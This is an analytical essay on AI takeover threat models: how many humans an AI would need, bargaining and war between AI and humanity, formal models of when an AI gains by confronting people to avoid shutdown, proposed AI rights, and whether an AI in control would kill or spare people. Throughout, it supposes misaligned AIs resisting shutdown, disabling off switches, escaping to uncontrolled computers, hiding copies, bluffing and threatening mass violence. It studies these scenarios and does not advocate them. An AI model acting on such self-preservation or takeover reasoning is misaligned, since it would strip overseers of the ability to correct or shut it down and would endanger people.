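Bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves from common materials, but their existence doesn't show that such machines could run an AI, or that anyone could design them without years of experiments. This route could be by far the fastest, though there is much less evidence about it than about robots.

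### How few people would be enough?

An AI needs only some of the world's eight billion people, and it will probably need fewer long before it needs none. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. That is less than 1% of humanity, although those people also need farmers, doctors and teachers.

Lee can imagine an intermediate stage in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. The AI would supply the expertise, so the workers would need little training. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people can. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

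Cotra and Lee disagree about how small this human workforce could be. Cotra thinks it is plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work with only thousands of people to help them. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because the work is spread out. People climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and cut down trees in remote forests. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be at the mine. He estimates that such jobs would require at least millions of people, and perhaps tens or hundreds of millions.

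If an AI needed tens of millions of people to keep its machines running, they would have bargaining power. The AI would have to keep something like a large country working, and a widespread strike could shut it down. If it needed only a few thousand, it could look for people who were willing to help, or threaten those who weren't. RentAHuman claimed to have half a million workers. Very few of them would knowingly help an AI do without humanity, but a few thousand might be enough.

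Nobody knows how quickly the number is falling. Cotra would like researchers to map the process of producing and running AI, from the mines to the data centres, and to track which steps still need people. Without such a map, people might not notice when they stopped being necessary. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people help here and there, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

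## When would taking control lead to mass violence?

In a war between an AI and humanity, people would die, and the AI might lose power stations, chip factories and workers that it needed. Wars between countries also harm both sides, and the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called the fact that they still happen the central puzzle about war. If both sides know that fighting will harm them, they should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than a war would.

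Suppose that an AI and humanity want the same resources, that the AI would win a war with probability 0.8, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the total by fighting. If they fight, the AI gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the resources on average, and humanity gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The AI would do better with any settlement that gives it more than 0.7, and humanity would do better with any that leaves it more than 0.1. Any split that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9 is therefore better for both sides than war.

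A settlement like this could still be a takeover. If people gave the AI 80% of the world's resources to avoid a war, it might well end up in charge of everything important.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would accept half of the resources rather than take a 50% chance of getting them all. An AI that could not achieve its goal at all without controlling nearly everything would not accept 80% of them, however destructive the war.

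### Why rational opponents still fight

Fearon thinks such bargaining fails for two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want at least 0.7 of the resources. If people think they have a 60% chance, they will want at least 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both. If the AI's estimate stays at 80%, no split is acceptable once people put their own chance above 40%, which is twice the 20% the AI gives them.

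The two sides could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. A side can also weaken itself by proving its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because they might then have prepared for the attack. An AI that could disable an army through a flaw in the army's software couldn't show people the flaw without giving them a chance to fix it.

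The other reason is that a side that is getting stronger can't make a believable promise to be generous later. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.2 today but 0.8 in a year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the resources. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand almost 0.9. The AI would be willing to promise people 0.75 for ever, since it can expect only 0.1 from a war today. But in a year nobody could make it keep that promise, so people do better to attack now. This is true even if they are sure the AI would never start a war, because they would still have to accept a peace that left them little more than 0.1.

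Surprise can also make promises harder to trust. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In the AI example, the two sides lose a combined 0.2 by fighting, so peace breaks down if the AI's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when people strike first.

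Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars on its own, since the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. It could matter more with AI, because people might win just by switching the AI off before it acted, and the AI might have a good chance only if its attack was a surprise.

### Why war with AI might be especially likely

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this theory to AI. He thinks both kinds of failure would be more likely between AI and people than between countries.

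The odds of winning a war are harder to estimate against AI than against another country. Countries can estimate how many weapons their enemies have, and they have often fought them before. Nobody has fought a war against AI, multiple-choice tests don't measure an AI's chance of winning one, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations. Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But he expects people and AIs to disagree about the odds, because AIs may analyse evidence differently, both sides may bluff, and many people may think of AI as a tool that could not possibly beat them.

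This argument is weaker if people have trustworthy AIs. They could ask one to estimate the odds, and it might reason much like the hostile AI. But the hostile AI could still know things that no trustworthy AI could work out, such as how many copies of itself it had hidden.

Goldstein's argument about promises seems stronger because it holds even if nobody misjudges anything. AI becomes more capable as companies use more computing power and data, and it may eventually improve itself. Sudden jumps in capability would be especially dangerous, since two sides can adjust a bargain more easily when power shifts gradually.

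Some of the most obvious concessions would themselves shift power. If the AI accepted an off switch, or people let it improve itself, the side that conceded would be less able to resist the other's next demand. It is hard to see what a compromise would look like. Powell (2006) argues more generally that when two sides seem to be fighting over something they can't divide, the real obstacle is that they can't commit to an agreement about it.

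Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. An AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing residents. Goldstein suggests creating targets for each side to spare, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list matching each human city with a cluster of computers. This might restrain an AI that needed those computers, but not one that had copied itself elsewhere.

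Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human abilities. Much weaker ones would pose little risk. He also thinks bargaining models don't apply when the gap in power is as large as the one between people and the ants whose hills they step on, because the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting. His conclusion therefore doesn't apply to an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence. It applies better to the period before one exists, or to a superintelligence that still has few computers and no robots.

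### When would an attempt be worthwhile?

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when an AI would gain by confronting people, without considering bargaining. The AI gets a reward r for each time step it keeps running. It values a reward one step away at a fraction g of the same reward now, so a patient AI has a g close to 1. At each step, people shut it down with probability p. If the AI confronts them, it takes a one-time loss of C, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

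If the AI never confronts people, it can expect rewards worth r/(1 − g(1 − p)). If it confronts them immediately, it gets −C + gr/(1 − g). Its gain from confrontation is the difference:

−C + gr/(1 − g) − r/(1 − g(1 − p))

With g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the AI's future is worth 99r if it is safe from shutdown and about 50.25r if it isn't. Confrontation is therefore better for the AI if C is less than about 48.75r. A less patient AI, with g = 0.9, would choose confrontation only if C were less than about 3.74r, even if people had a 10% chance of shutting it down at every step.

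"Confrontation" here means ending the threat of shutdown, which might not involve killing anyone. The AI could disable its off switch or escape to computers that people don't control. Saklakov gives an aligned AI an enormous C because it would hate to harm or disobey people. Thorstad's reluctant bank robber would have a large C for similar reasons.

Saklakov also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability q, and an AI that fails gets nothing more, confrontation is worth 99qr − C. Even if C is zero, confrontation is the better choice only when q is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. If C is 20r, q has to be above about 71%.

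These odds depend heavily on how likely people are to shut the AI down and on what it would gain from control. The table gives the chance of success that an AI with g = 0.99 would need.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Attempt costs nothing | Attempt costs 20r | Attempt costs nothing and control brings 10r per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | Never worthwhile | 9% |
| 1% | 51% | 71% | 5% |
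| 10% | 9% | 29% | 1% |

The last column matters because Saklakov's AI gets the same reward per step after a takeover as before, so it gains only safety. An AI with an open-ended goal might get far more from controlling the world's resources, so it could have a reason to attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail.

The bottom row is also worrying because AI companies replace their models often. An AI that expected its developers to retire it soon would have little to lose. Even a 1% chance of shutdown per step adds up to about 63% over a hundred steps.

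Saklakov argues that if the AI would gain from confrontation and both sides know it, people should shut it down first. The AI, expecting this, has even more reason to act. Peace can then last only if the AI would lose by confronting people. In practice, people would not know whether the AI would gain or lose, and Saklakov thinks checking a complex AI's incentives may take an impossible amount of computation. People might therefore attack a harmless AI or trust a dangerous one.

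### Weak and overwhelming AIs

An AI that could only just win would have the strongest reason to use violence. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if an AI killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down, many other people would retaliate. A small attack could therefore be worse for the AI than none. The AI might instead try to kill so many people that nobody could fight back, or threaten to do so until governments surrendered. Nobody would die if the threat worked, but if people thought the AI was bluffing, it might attack to show that it wasn't.

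A weak AI would probably also need human workers, so it would do better to threaten people, or to attack only those who could stop it.

An AI would have the most reason to use mass killing to win if it could survive without people but couldn't defeat them by gentler means. That combination may be rare, because an AI with enough robots to run an economy would usually have other ways to win. But an AI might misjudge how much it needed people, or think it could manage with the survivors.

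An overwhelmingly powerful AI might take control without threatening or killing anyone. It could take over the computers that armies depend on, or persuade military commanders not to resist. Suppose it had a 0.99 probability of winning a war for all resources, and the war would inflict losses equal to 0.001 of their value on the AI and 0.1 on people. The AI could expect a net gain worth 0.989 of the resources from fighting, so it would refuse any settlement that gave it less. People would do better to surrender everything than to fight, because they could expect a net loss from war. They would have almost no bargaining power, even if the takeover was bloodless. This doesn't settle whether the AI would have a reason to kill them once it was secure.

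An AI that doesn't need to kill might do it anyway. If mass killing were slightly faster or safer than a bloodless takeover, an AI that placed no value on human life would choose it. A universal superintelligence would have more ways to take control peacefully than a weaker AI, but it would use them only if they suited its goals better than violence did.

An AI that expects to become stronger has a good reason to wait, as Karnofsky suggested. Suppose the AI in Saklakov's example has a 60% chance of success now and would have a 95% chance after ten more steps. If the attempt itself causes the AI no losses, trying now is worth about 59r, while waiting is worth about 86r after accounting for the risk that people shut it down in the meantime. The advantage of waiting makes a violent early attempt less likely.

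By contrast, an AI that expects a newer model with different goals to replace it might try to take control despite poor odds, because it will never have better ones.

### Failed attempts and rival AIs

A failed takeover could still kill a great many people. Salib and Goldstein note that a side close to defeat may destroy its own resources to stop the enemy from using them, as retreating armies have burned their crops. Either people or the AI could do this. Stopping the AI might be harmful too. According to a RAND report they cite, doing so could require a global internet shutdown, which would disrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries.

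A small failure could also prevent a larger one, if it frightened people into controlling AI more carefully. But other misaligned AIs might act sooner if they expected people to start shutting down more systems.

Rival AIs could also make waiting more dangerous for an AI. Saklakov suggests that one misaligned AI might confront people early to get ahead of another. The AIs might then fight each other, and people could die even if they weren't the main targets.

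Goldstein proposes making AIs that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to coordinate against people. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate an attack. But Saklakov conjectures that where there are several AIs, a single one with a reason to seize power could start a conflict that drew in all the others. Variety would therefore make a joint takeover harder, but it would also give people more kinds of AI to check, and one dangerous kind might be enough to start a war.

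### Could people offer AIs a deal?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some legal rights to make peace more attractive. They begin with a simple game, using illustrative numbers, between humanity and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. If both leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

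Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein think that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. They don't think a promise never to shut it down would work either. People would gain by breaking the promise as AI improved, and the AI would know this.

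Instead, they would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. For example, people could give an AI some computing power for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce a small bargain like this, but after a war there might be nobody left to bring a case. If such trades continued for long enough, they could be worth more to both sides than a successful attack, though it is unclear how long people would have anything to sell.

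Even with trade, peace would not be guaranteed. Each side does best by cooperating if it expects cooperation, but it still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving the AI legal rights would help by showing it that people meant to cooperate.

But the AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to stop trading and take everything. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also advise against giving AIs a broad right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. These limits seem sensible, but they would last only as long as people could enforce them.

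*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a similar reason to doubt that a partnership would last. In its model, people can influence an AI by supplying things it needs, such as labour and chips, and by inflicting losses on it. It also includes Fearon's problem that a side whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. A contract might keep the peace for years and still fail once the AI no longer needed those supplies or feared those losses. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that had nothing to gain from trade and could win a war with almost no losses.

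They argue that rights are still much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. But they assume that an AI of moderate power would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so rights could hardly make an attack more likely. If the AI would have stayed peaceful anyway, because it cared about people or had little chance of winning, then letting it build up a fortune could create a new danger. The case for rights therefore depends heavily on the game's starting assumption about how likely war is without them.

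One practical problem is that companies have little reason to let an AI they own keep part of what it earns unless the law requires it, and laws change slowly. It is also unclear who would be bound by a contract with an AI that has a million copies. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies that share a goal and can coordinate as a single actor, but they do not answer the general question.

Smaller deals might be easier, such as a company promising to keep an AI running on a few computers after replacing it with a newer model. In the table, lowering the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the chance of success the AI would need before trying to take control from 51% to 92%, if the attempt itself does not reduce its reward. But the promise works only if the AI believes it and mainly wants to keep running. If control would bring the AI ten times the reward, the same promise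 raises the chance it needs only from 5% to 9%. To prevent an attack by such an AI, people would have to offer it much more than survival, or make its chance of winning very small.

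## What would an AI in control gain by killing people?

Suppose an AI has taken control, its robots do all the work it needs, and nobody can switch it off. Suppose also that it is indifferent to people, so it would give up nothing either to keep them alive or to have them dead. It would then kill people if their deaths were useful to it, or if keeping them alive interfered with its goals.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI in control would have more than enough reasons to kill people. The simplest is that people and all other living things contain matter and energy it could use. As Yudkowsky put it in a line Soares quotes, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning the living things on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that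 area. The AI could use that energy to think, build or launch spacecraft a little sooner.

This is not much energy by the standards of the solar system. Even if every square metre of the planet held ten days' worth of sunlight, the total would be less than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. An AI would gain even less from human bodies, since all eight billion together have less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

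Soares argues that an AI could take both the asteroids and the Earth's forests, in reply to the common view that it would ignore the Earth and mine asteroids instead. An indifferent AI would burn the forests if they held more energy than it took to collect them, however much energy there was elsewhere.

### Sunlight

An AI with large ambitions would want the Sun more than anything on Earth. The essay *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI could collect its light with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star. Soares argues that the Earth would then freeze, so the AI could kill everyone without attacking them.

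The solar system probably has enough material to surround the Sun with collectors, because they could be thin. Mercury alone contains enough matter to form a layer more than a millimetre thick around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

The Earth is less certain to freeze than Soares suggests. Collectors that use sunlight have to get rid of the energy as heat, and if they radiated it evenly in all directions, about as much energy as before would reach the Earth, but as infrared. The planet might stay warm, but it would be dark, and plants can't grow on infrared, so people would starve unless someone supplied light or food.

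A Dyson sphere would also take time to build, and the AI might have made the Earth uninhabitable long before it was finished.

### Waste heat

Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's essay that rapid industrialisation wrecking the climate is a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt likewise expects that people would probably die as a by-product of industrial expansion if the AIs in power had no motive to keep them alive. The AIs might boil the oceans, strip the land for materials, or kill people who were only slightly in the way.

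Industry could make the Earth too hot even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can shed heat only by radiating it into space. In the 80,000 Hours podcast *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher, discusses an economy in which AI does almost all the work. The podcast's introduction describes waste heat as the physical limit that would be hardest to engineer around in such an economy.

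The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and civilisation uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or one part in 6,000. Energy use would have to grow 60-fold, or double about six times, for waste heat to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight.

The heat a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C). To radiate 1% more heat, its temperature must be multiplied by 1.01^(1/4), a rise of about 0.25%, or 0.7 °C. The table repeats this calculation for larger amounts of heat.

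| Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Doublings of energy use | Rough warming | Time if use grows 1% a year | Time if use doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.9 | 0.7 °C | 410 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 9.2 | 7 °C | 640 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 12.6 | 55 °C | 870 years | 13 years |

These temperatures are probably too low. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and effects like this could roughly triple the warming in the first row. The average of 70 °C in the last row would kill people almost everywhere even without such effects. The slow-growth column agrees with *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which calculated that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by around 1% a year.

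If energy use doubled every year, people would have little warning. After six years, waste heat would still have caused less warming than people's greenhouse gases already have, but less than seven years later it would make the planet deadly. Machines can work at temperatures that would kill a person, so the AI might have no reason of its own to stop in time.

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than nuclear power stations, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they can't supply more energy than the sunlight that reaches them, and they take up land that people use to grow food. An AI that wanted more energy would need nuclear fusion or power beamed down from space, and both would add heat.

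It could also put its new industry in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as the Earth does. An expanding AI would therefore probably leave the Earth eventually, and people's survival would depend on how much it built here first.

### The price of sparing people

The price of leaving the Earth its sunlight is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius, 6.4 million metres. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is 150 billion metres, sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth therefore intercepts this fraction of it:

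πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth would lose less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

The AI would lose even less by keeping people in shelters. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more energy, but still far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth.

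The larger drawback of sparing people is probably delay. To keep the Earth habitable, an AI might have to stop building here earlier than it would like, or protect people before it continued. Christiano guesses this would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month.

A delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the region we could ever affect from here contains about 20 billion galaxies and loses about three a year. Its volume shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion a year, so an AI that waited a month would lose one part in 60 billion. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect. The proportion lost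 is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, or 60 billion months.

Christiano estimated that an AI could increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion by killing everyone. By Ord's figures, that range corresponds to a delay of between five years and about two days, so the month is well within it. Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people alive in their own bodies would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. He thinks preserving the Earth's environment would take more than sheltering people, but still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, with their minds copied from their brains and run on computers, might take about a trillionth.

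The month is a guess, and nobody has calculated it from a detailed plan of how an AI would expand. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If sparing people delayed the AI by ten years, it would lose one part in 500 million, or one part in 5 million if the delay were a thousand years.

Soares argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would not give up even a trillionth of its resources to spare them. When Christiano and others objected that sparing people would take very few resources, Soares replied that his essay was not about whether an AI would care a little. Both arguments seem right. Complete indifference would very likely be fatal, but an AI might need only a very small motive to spare people.

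### When the price is not small

An impatient AI could lose much more by waiting to keep people alive. If it values a reward 10% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by about 0.9%, roughly 500 million times as much as one part in 60 billion. A slight preference for keeping people alive would not be enough to make it wait.

As in Saklakov's model, though, a very impatient AI would have less reason to confront people. Greenblatt adds that it would be more willing to accept a deal with them.

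Competition between AIs could also give them a reason not to spare people. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry, and one stops growing for a month to protect people while the other keeps growing. If industry doubles every six months, the AI that paused ends up with 47% of the total. If it doubles every month, that AI ends up with 33%. Neither AI gains much just from reaching the rest of the universe a month earlier, but each could lose a large share of it to the other by falling behind.

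Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares disagrees because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage so easily that any fight over resources would be short.

The rivals could avoid this loss by agreeing to slow down together, and as a group they would lose very little by doing so. Superintelligent AIs might be good at making such agreements, but at least one of them would have to bring up people. As one of Soares's readers put it, several AIs might divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. An AI's lack of interest in expanding would not be enough to protect people either, because if another AI wanted to expand, someone would have to stop it or reach an agreement with it.

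The calculation also changes if an AI's goals concern the Earth specifically. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre. The other 20 billion galaxies would be no use to it, so leaving a tenth of the Earth's surface for people would give it a tenth less of what it wanted. It could still move people elsewhere if it had a reason to.

Even if keeping people alive took very few resources, an AI might neglect to do it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at looking after very small priorities that have little to do with their main work. He considers this a plausible but unlikely way for an AI to let people die. An AI planning the industry of a whole solar system might handle such details better than a company does.

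### The risk of a rival

People who had built one superintelligence might build another. The first AI could probably defeat any resistance from people alone, but a second superintelligence with different goals might threaten it. Soares argues that killing everyone would be easier than designing all of the AI's infrastructure to withstand whatever people built next. It also sounds easier to him than monitoring people who would keep trying to evade surveillance.

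Shulman replied in the same discussion that guarding people would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, and running them would not take much energy compared with keeping the people alive. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which uses 20 watts, ten guards for each of eight billion people would need 1.6 × 10¹² watts, less than one part in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. Shulman also points out that the guards would be more copies of AIs and robots that the AI was already using elsewhere.

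Soares again answers that an AI that doesn't care about people at all has no reason to spend resources on guards, however few it would need.

The risk that the guards would fail could matter more than the resources they would use. If sparing people gave them a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival that took everything, the AI would lose, on average, a billionth of its future. That is about 60 times as much as it would lose from a month's delay. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could make the chance much smaller than that, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems plausible once an AI has factories throughout the solar system, but less so in the first months after a takeover, when people still know where the chip factories are and the AI has far fewer resources for watching people.

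An AI could also stop people from building a rival superintelligence without killing anyone. Building one takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the AI could confiscate them and close the factories that make them. One reader argued that because this would be so easy, fear of a rival would be the deciding reason to kill people in only a very narrow range of cases. Another suggested destroying all of humanity's technology, since people without it could not build a superintelligence any time soon. But most people depend on that technology for food, so destroying it could kill billions. Confiscating the chips would be far less deadly and would probably be enough.

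### Hostility

All of this assumes that the AI doesn't care whether people live or die. It might instead want them dead, or want to do something to them as bad as death, such as rewiring their brains so that they approve of the AI. Greenblatt suggests that training could give an AI goals about people, because people feature so heavily in it. He thinks active hostility is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on such goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the people alive now. An AI might also threaten people to pressure someone else who cares about them.

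If killing people gains an AI so little, a weak dislike of them or a weak preference for keeping them alive could determine whether it kills them. Christiano argues that even tiny preferences in either direction would outweigh the resources at stake.

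## Would people still be worth trading with or keeping for their knowledge?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because they were useful. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence would often gain more by trading with people or taxing them than by taking everything they have. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare, and its goal is to make paperclips, which require zinc that people own.

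The AI will buy zinc instead of stealing it if a government can punish it for theft and the AI believes the threat. People will carry out the threat only if punishing the AI harms them less than putting up with the theft. They might shut down one data centre over a stolen shipment, but probably not the whole internet.

Suppose instead that no government can punish an AI, but several AIs each rule a territory. People can then take their skills to another territory. An AI that takes everything gets a lot of zinc once and much less afterwards because people leave, so a patient AI takes little enough that they stay. Thompson assumes that the other AIs would treat the refugees better. If none of them had any use for more people, the refugees would have nowhere to go.

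Even a single AI that ruled everyone might spare people. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure dictator has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce, because he can tax them for years and loses money if he ruins them.

For example, suppose the AI takes a share t of people's output, and they work less the more it takes, producing 100(1 − t) a year. The AI's yearly income is then

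100t(1 − t)

The AI's tax revenue is highest when the tax rate t is one half, at which people produce 50 and the AI gets 25. The AI could instead seize a whole year's output of 100 by surprise, after which people would produce nothing more for it to take. Let d be its yearly discount factor, the value it places today on a reward of 1 a year from now. Taxing people forever is worth 25/(1 − d), which is more than 100 if d is above 0.75. Even an AI that valued a reward 10% less for each year it had to wait would prefer taxes, because its d would be 0.9.

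Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could make backups of itself and last indefinitely. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful but short-sighted AI would have more reason to take everything at once.

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because rivals could soon push it out. People would then produce just enough to live on, because the AI would steal any surplus. To get more zinc, the AI would have to pay in advance, and people would produce the zinc to settle the debt. An AI too impatient to wait for delivery would leave them alone. Thompson adapted this from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

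Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI ruling people who can't punish or escape it. But this conclusion depends on the AI wanting something that people make. The AI he describes can trade with people, tax them, rob them or ignore them, but it can't replace them.

### Replacing the workers

Suppose machines on the same land would yield 30 a year after upkeep. People produce 50 but keep half, so the AI gets 25 from them. It would do better to seize 100 now and give the land to machines from next year.

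| Yearly discount factor | Seize everything once | Tax for ever | Seize everything, then use machines | Most the AI would pay for the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 130 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 190 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 250 | 370 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,500 | 3,070 | 570 |

Patience made the AI less willing to steal from people, but here it makes the AI more willing to invest in replacing them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would give up almost five years' worth of taxes to get the machines, and with 0.99, almost 23 years' worth.

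If the machines yielded only 20 a year, the most patient AI in the table would go on taxing people. So the argument depends on whether people can give an AI more than machines could from the same land, energy and materials. They can while an AI still needs human labour, but once it is self-sufficient, it would need some other reason to keep them.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, and that people might be able to pay it to stop doing harmful things such as polluting. But they would probably have little to pay with, since the AI would not need their work and could take their land or sunlight if it wanted them.

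### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson thinks a much stronger AI would still value human work because of comparative advantage, a principle economists credit to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ.

Yudkowsky gives an example of trade that benefits both sides in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The country of Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia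 works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

A superintelligence might likewise leave zinc to people because it had more valuable work to do, such as interstellar engineering, which is Thompson's example. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that some work will be left for people because they are short of time while AI is short of computing power.

But the principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people would gain. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that it shows who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. Around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

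An AI would not pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work. Suppose a machine could do someone's daily work using half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. At 100 watts, a human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so that person could earn at most about a fifth of the energy their body needs. They would still be better off trading than not, but they would starve without another source of food.

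Human labor could lose much of its value even without a takeover. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. But earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people. An AI that could do every task, including new ones, might push wages below what a person needs to live.

Something similar has already happened to horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. Owners could still have found jobs for the horses, but those jobs would not have paid for their feed. Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that remain now that they are no longer economically useful are there because some people like having them around.

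Unlike horses, people can own land. A family with a farm could live off it even if nobody would pay for their work, but only if the AI respected their property, and comparative advantage gives it no reason to do so. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of an AI that could make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. The AI would much rather take the energy than buy the video, so it would trade only if something already stopped it from stealing.

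Governments can provide that protection while people are in charge. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects governments to tax AI's owners or limit its energy use so that it doesn't price people out of food. That is a reasonable hope until a takeover, after which the AI would decide whether to limit itself.

### A better trading partner

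Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it didn't have to pay. People haven't done this to cows because they don't yet know how to turn the parts of a cow into something more useful than a cow. Soares thinks the number of cows might collapse if laboratories learn to grow good meat. By the same reasoning, people would be safer under an AI that couldn't yet rearrange their atoms this way.

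Yudkowsky compares trading for sunlight to selling a biscuit to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he would enjoy it that much and couldn't buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, people could trade their work for the Earth's sunlight only if they could use that sunlight to do more for the AI than it could do with the sunlight itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

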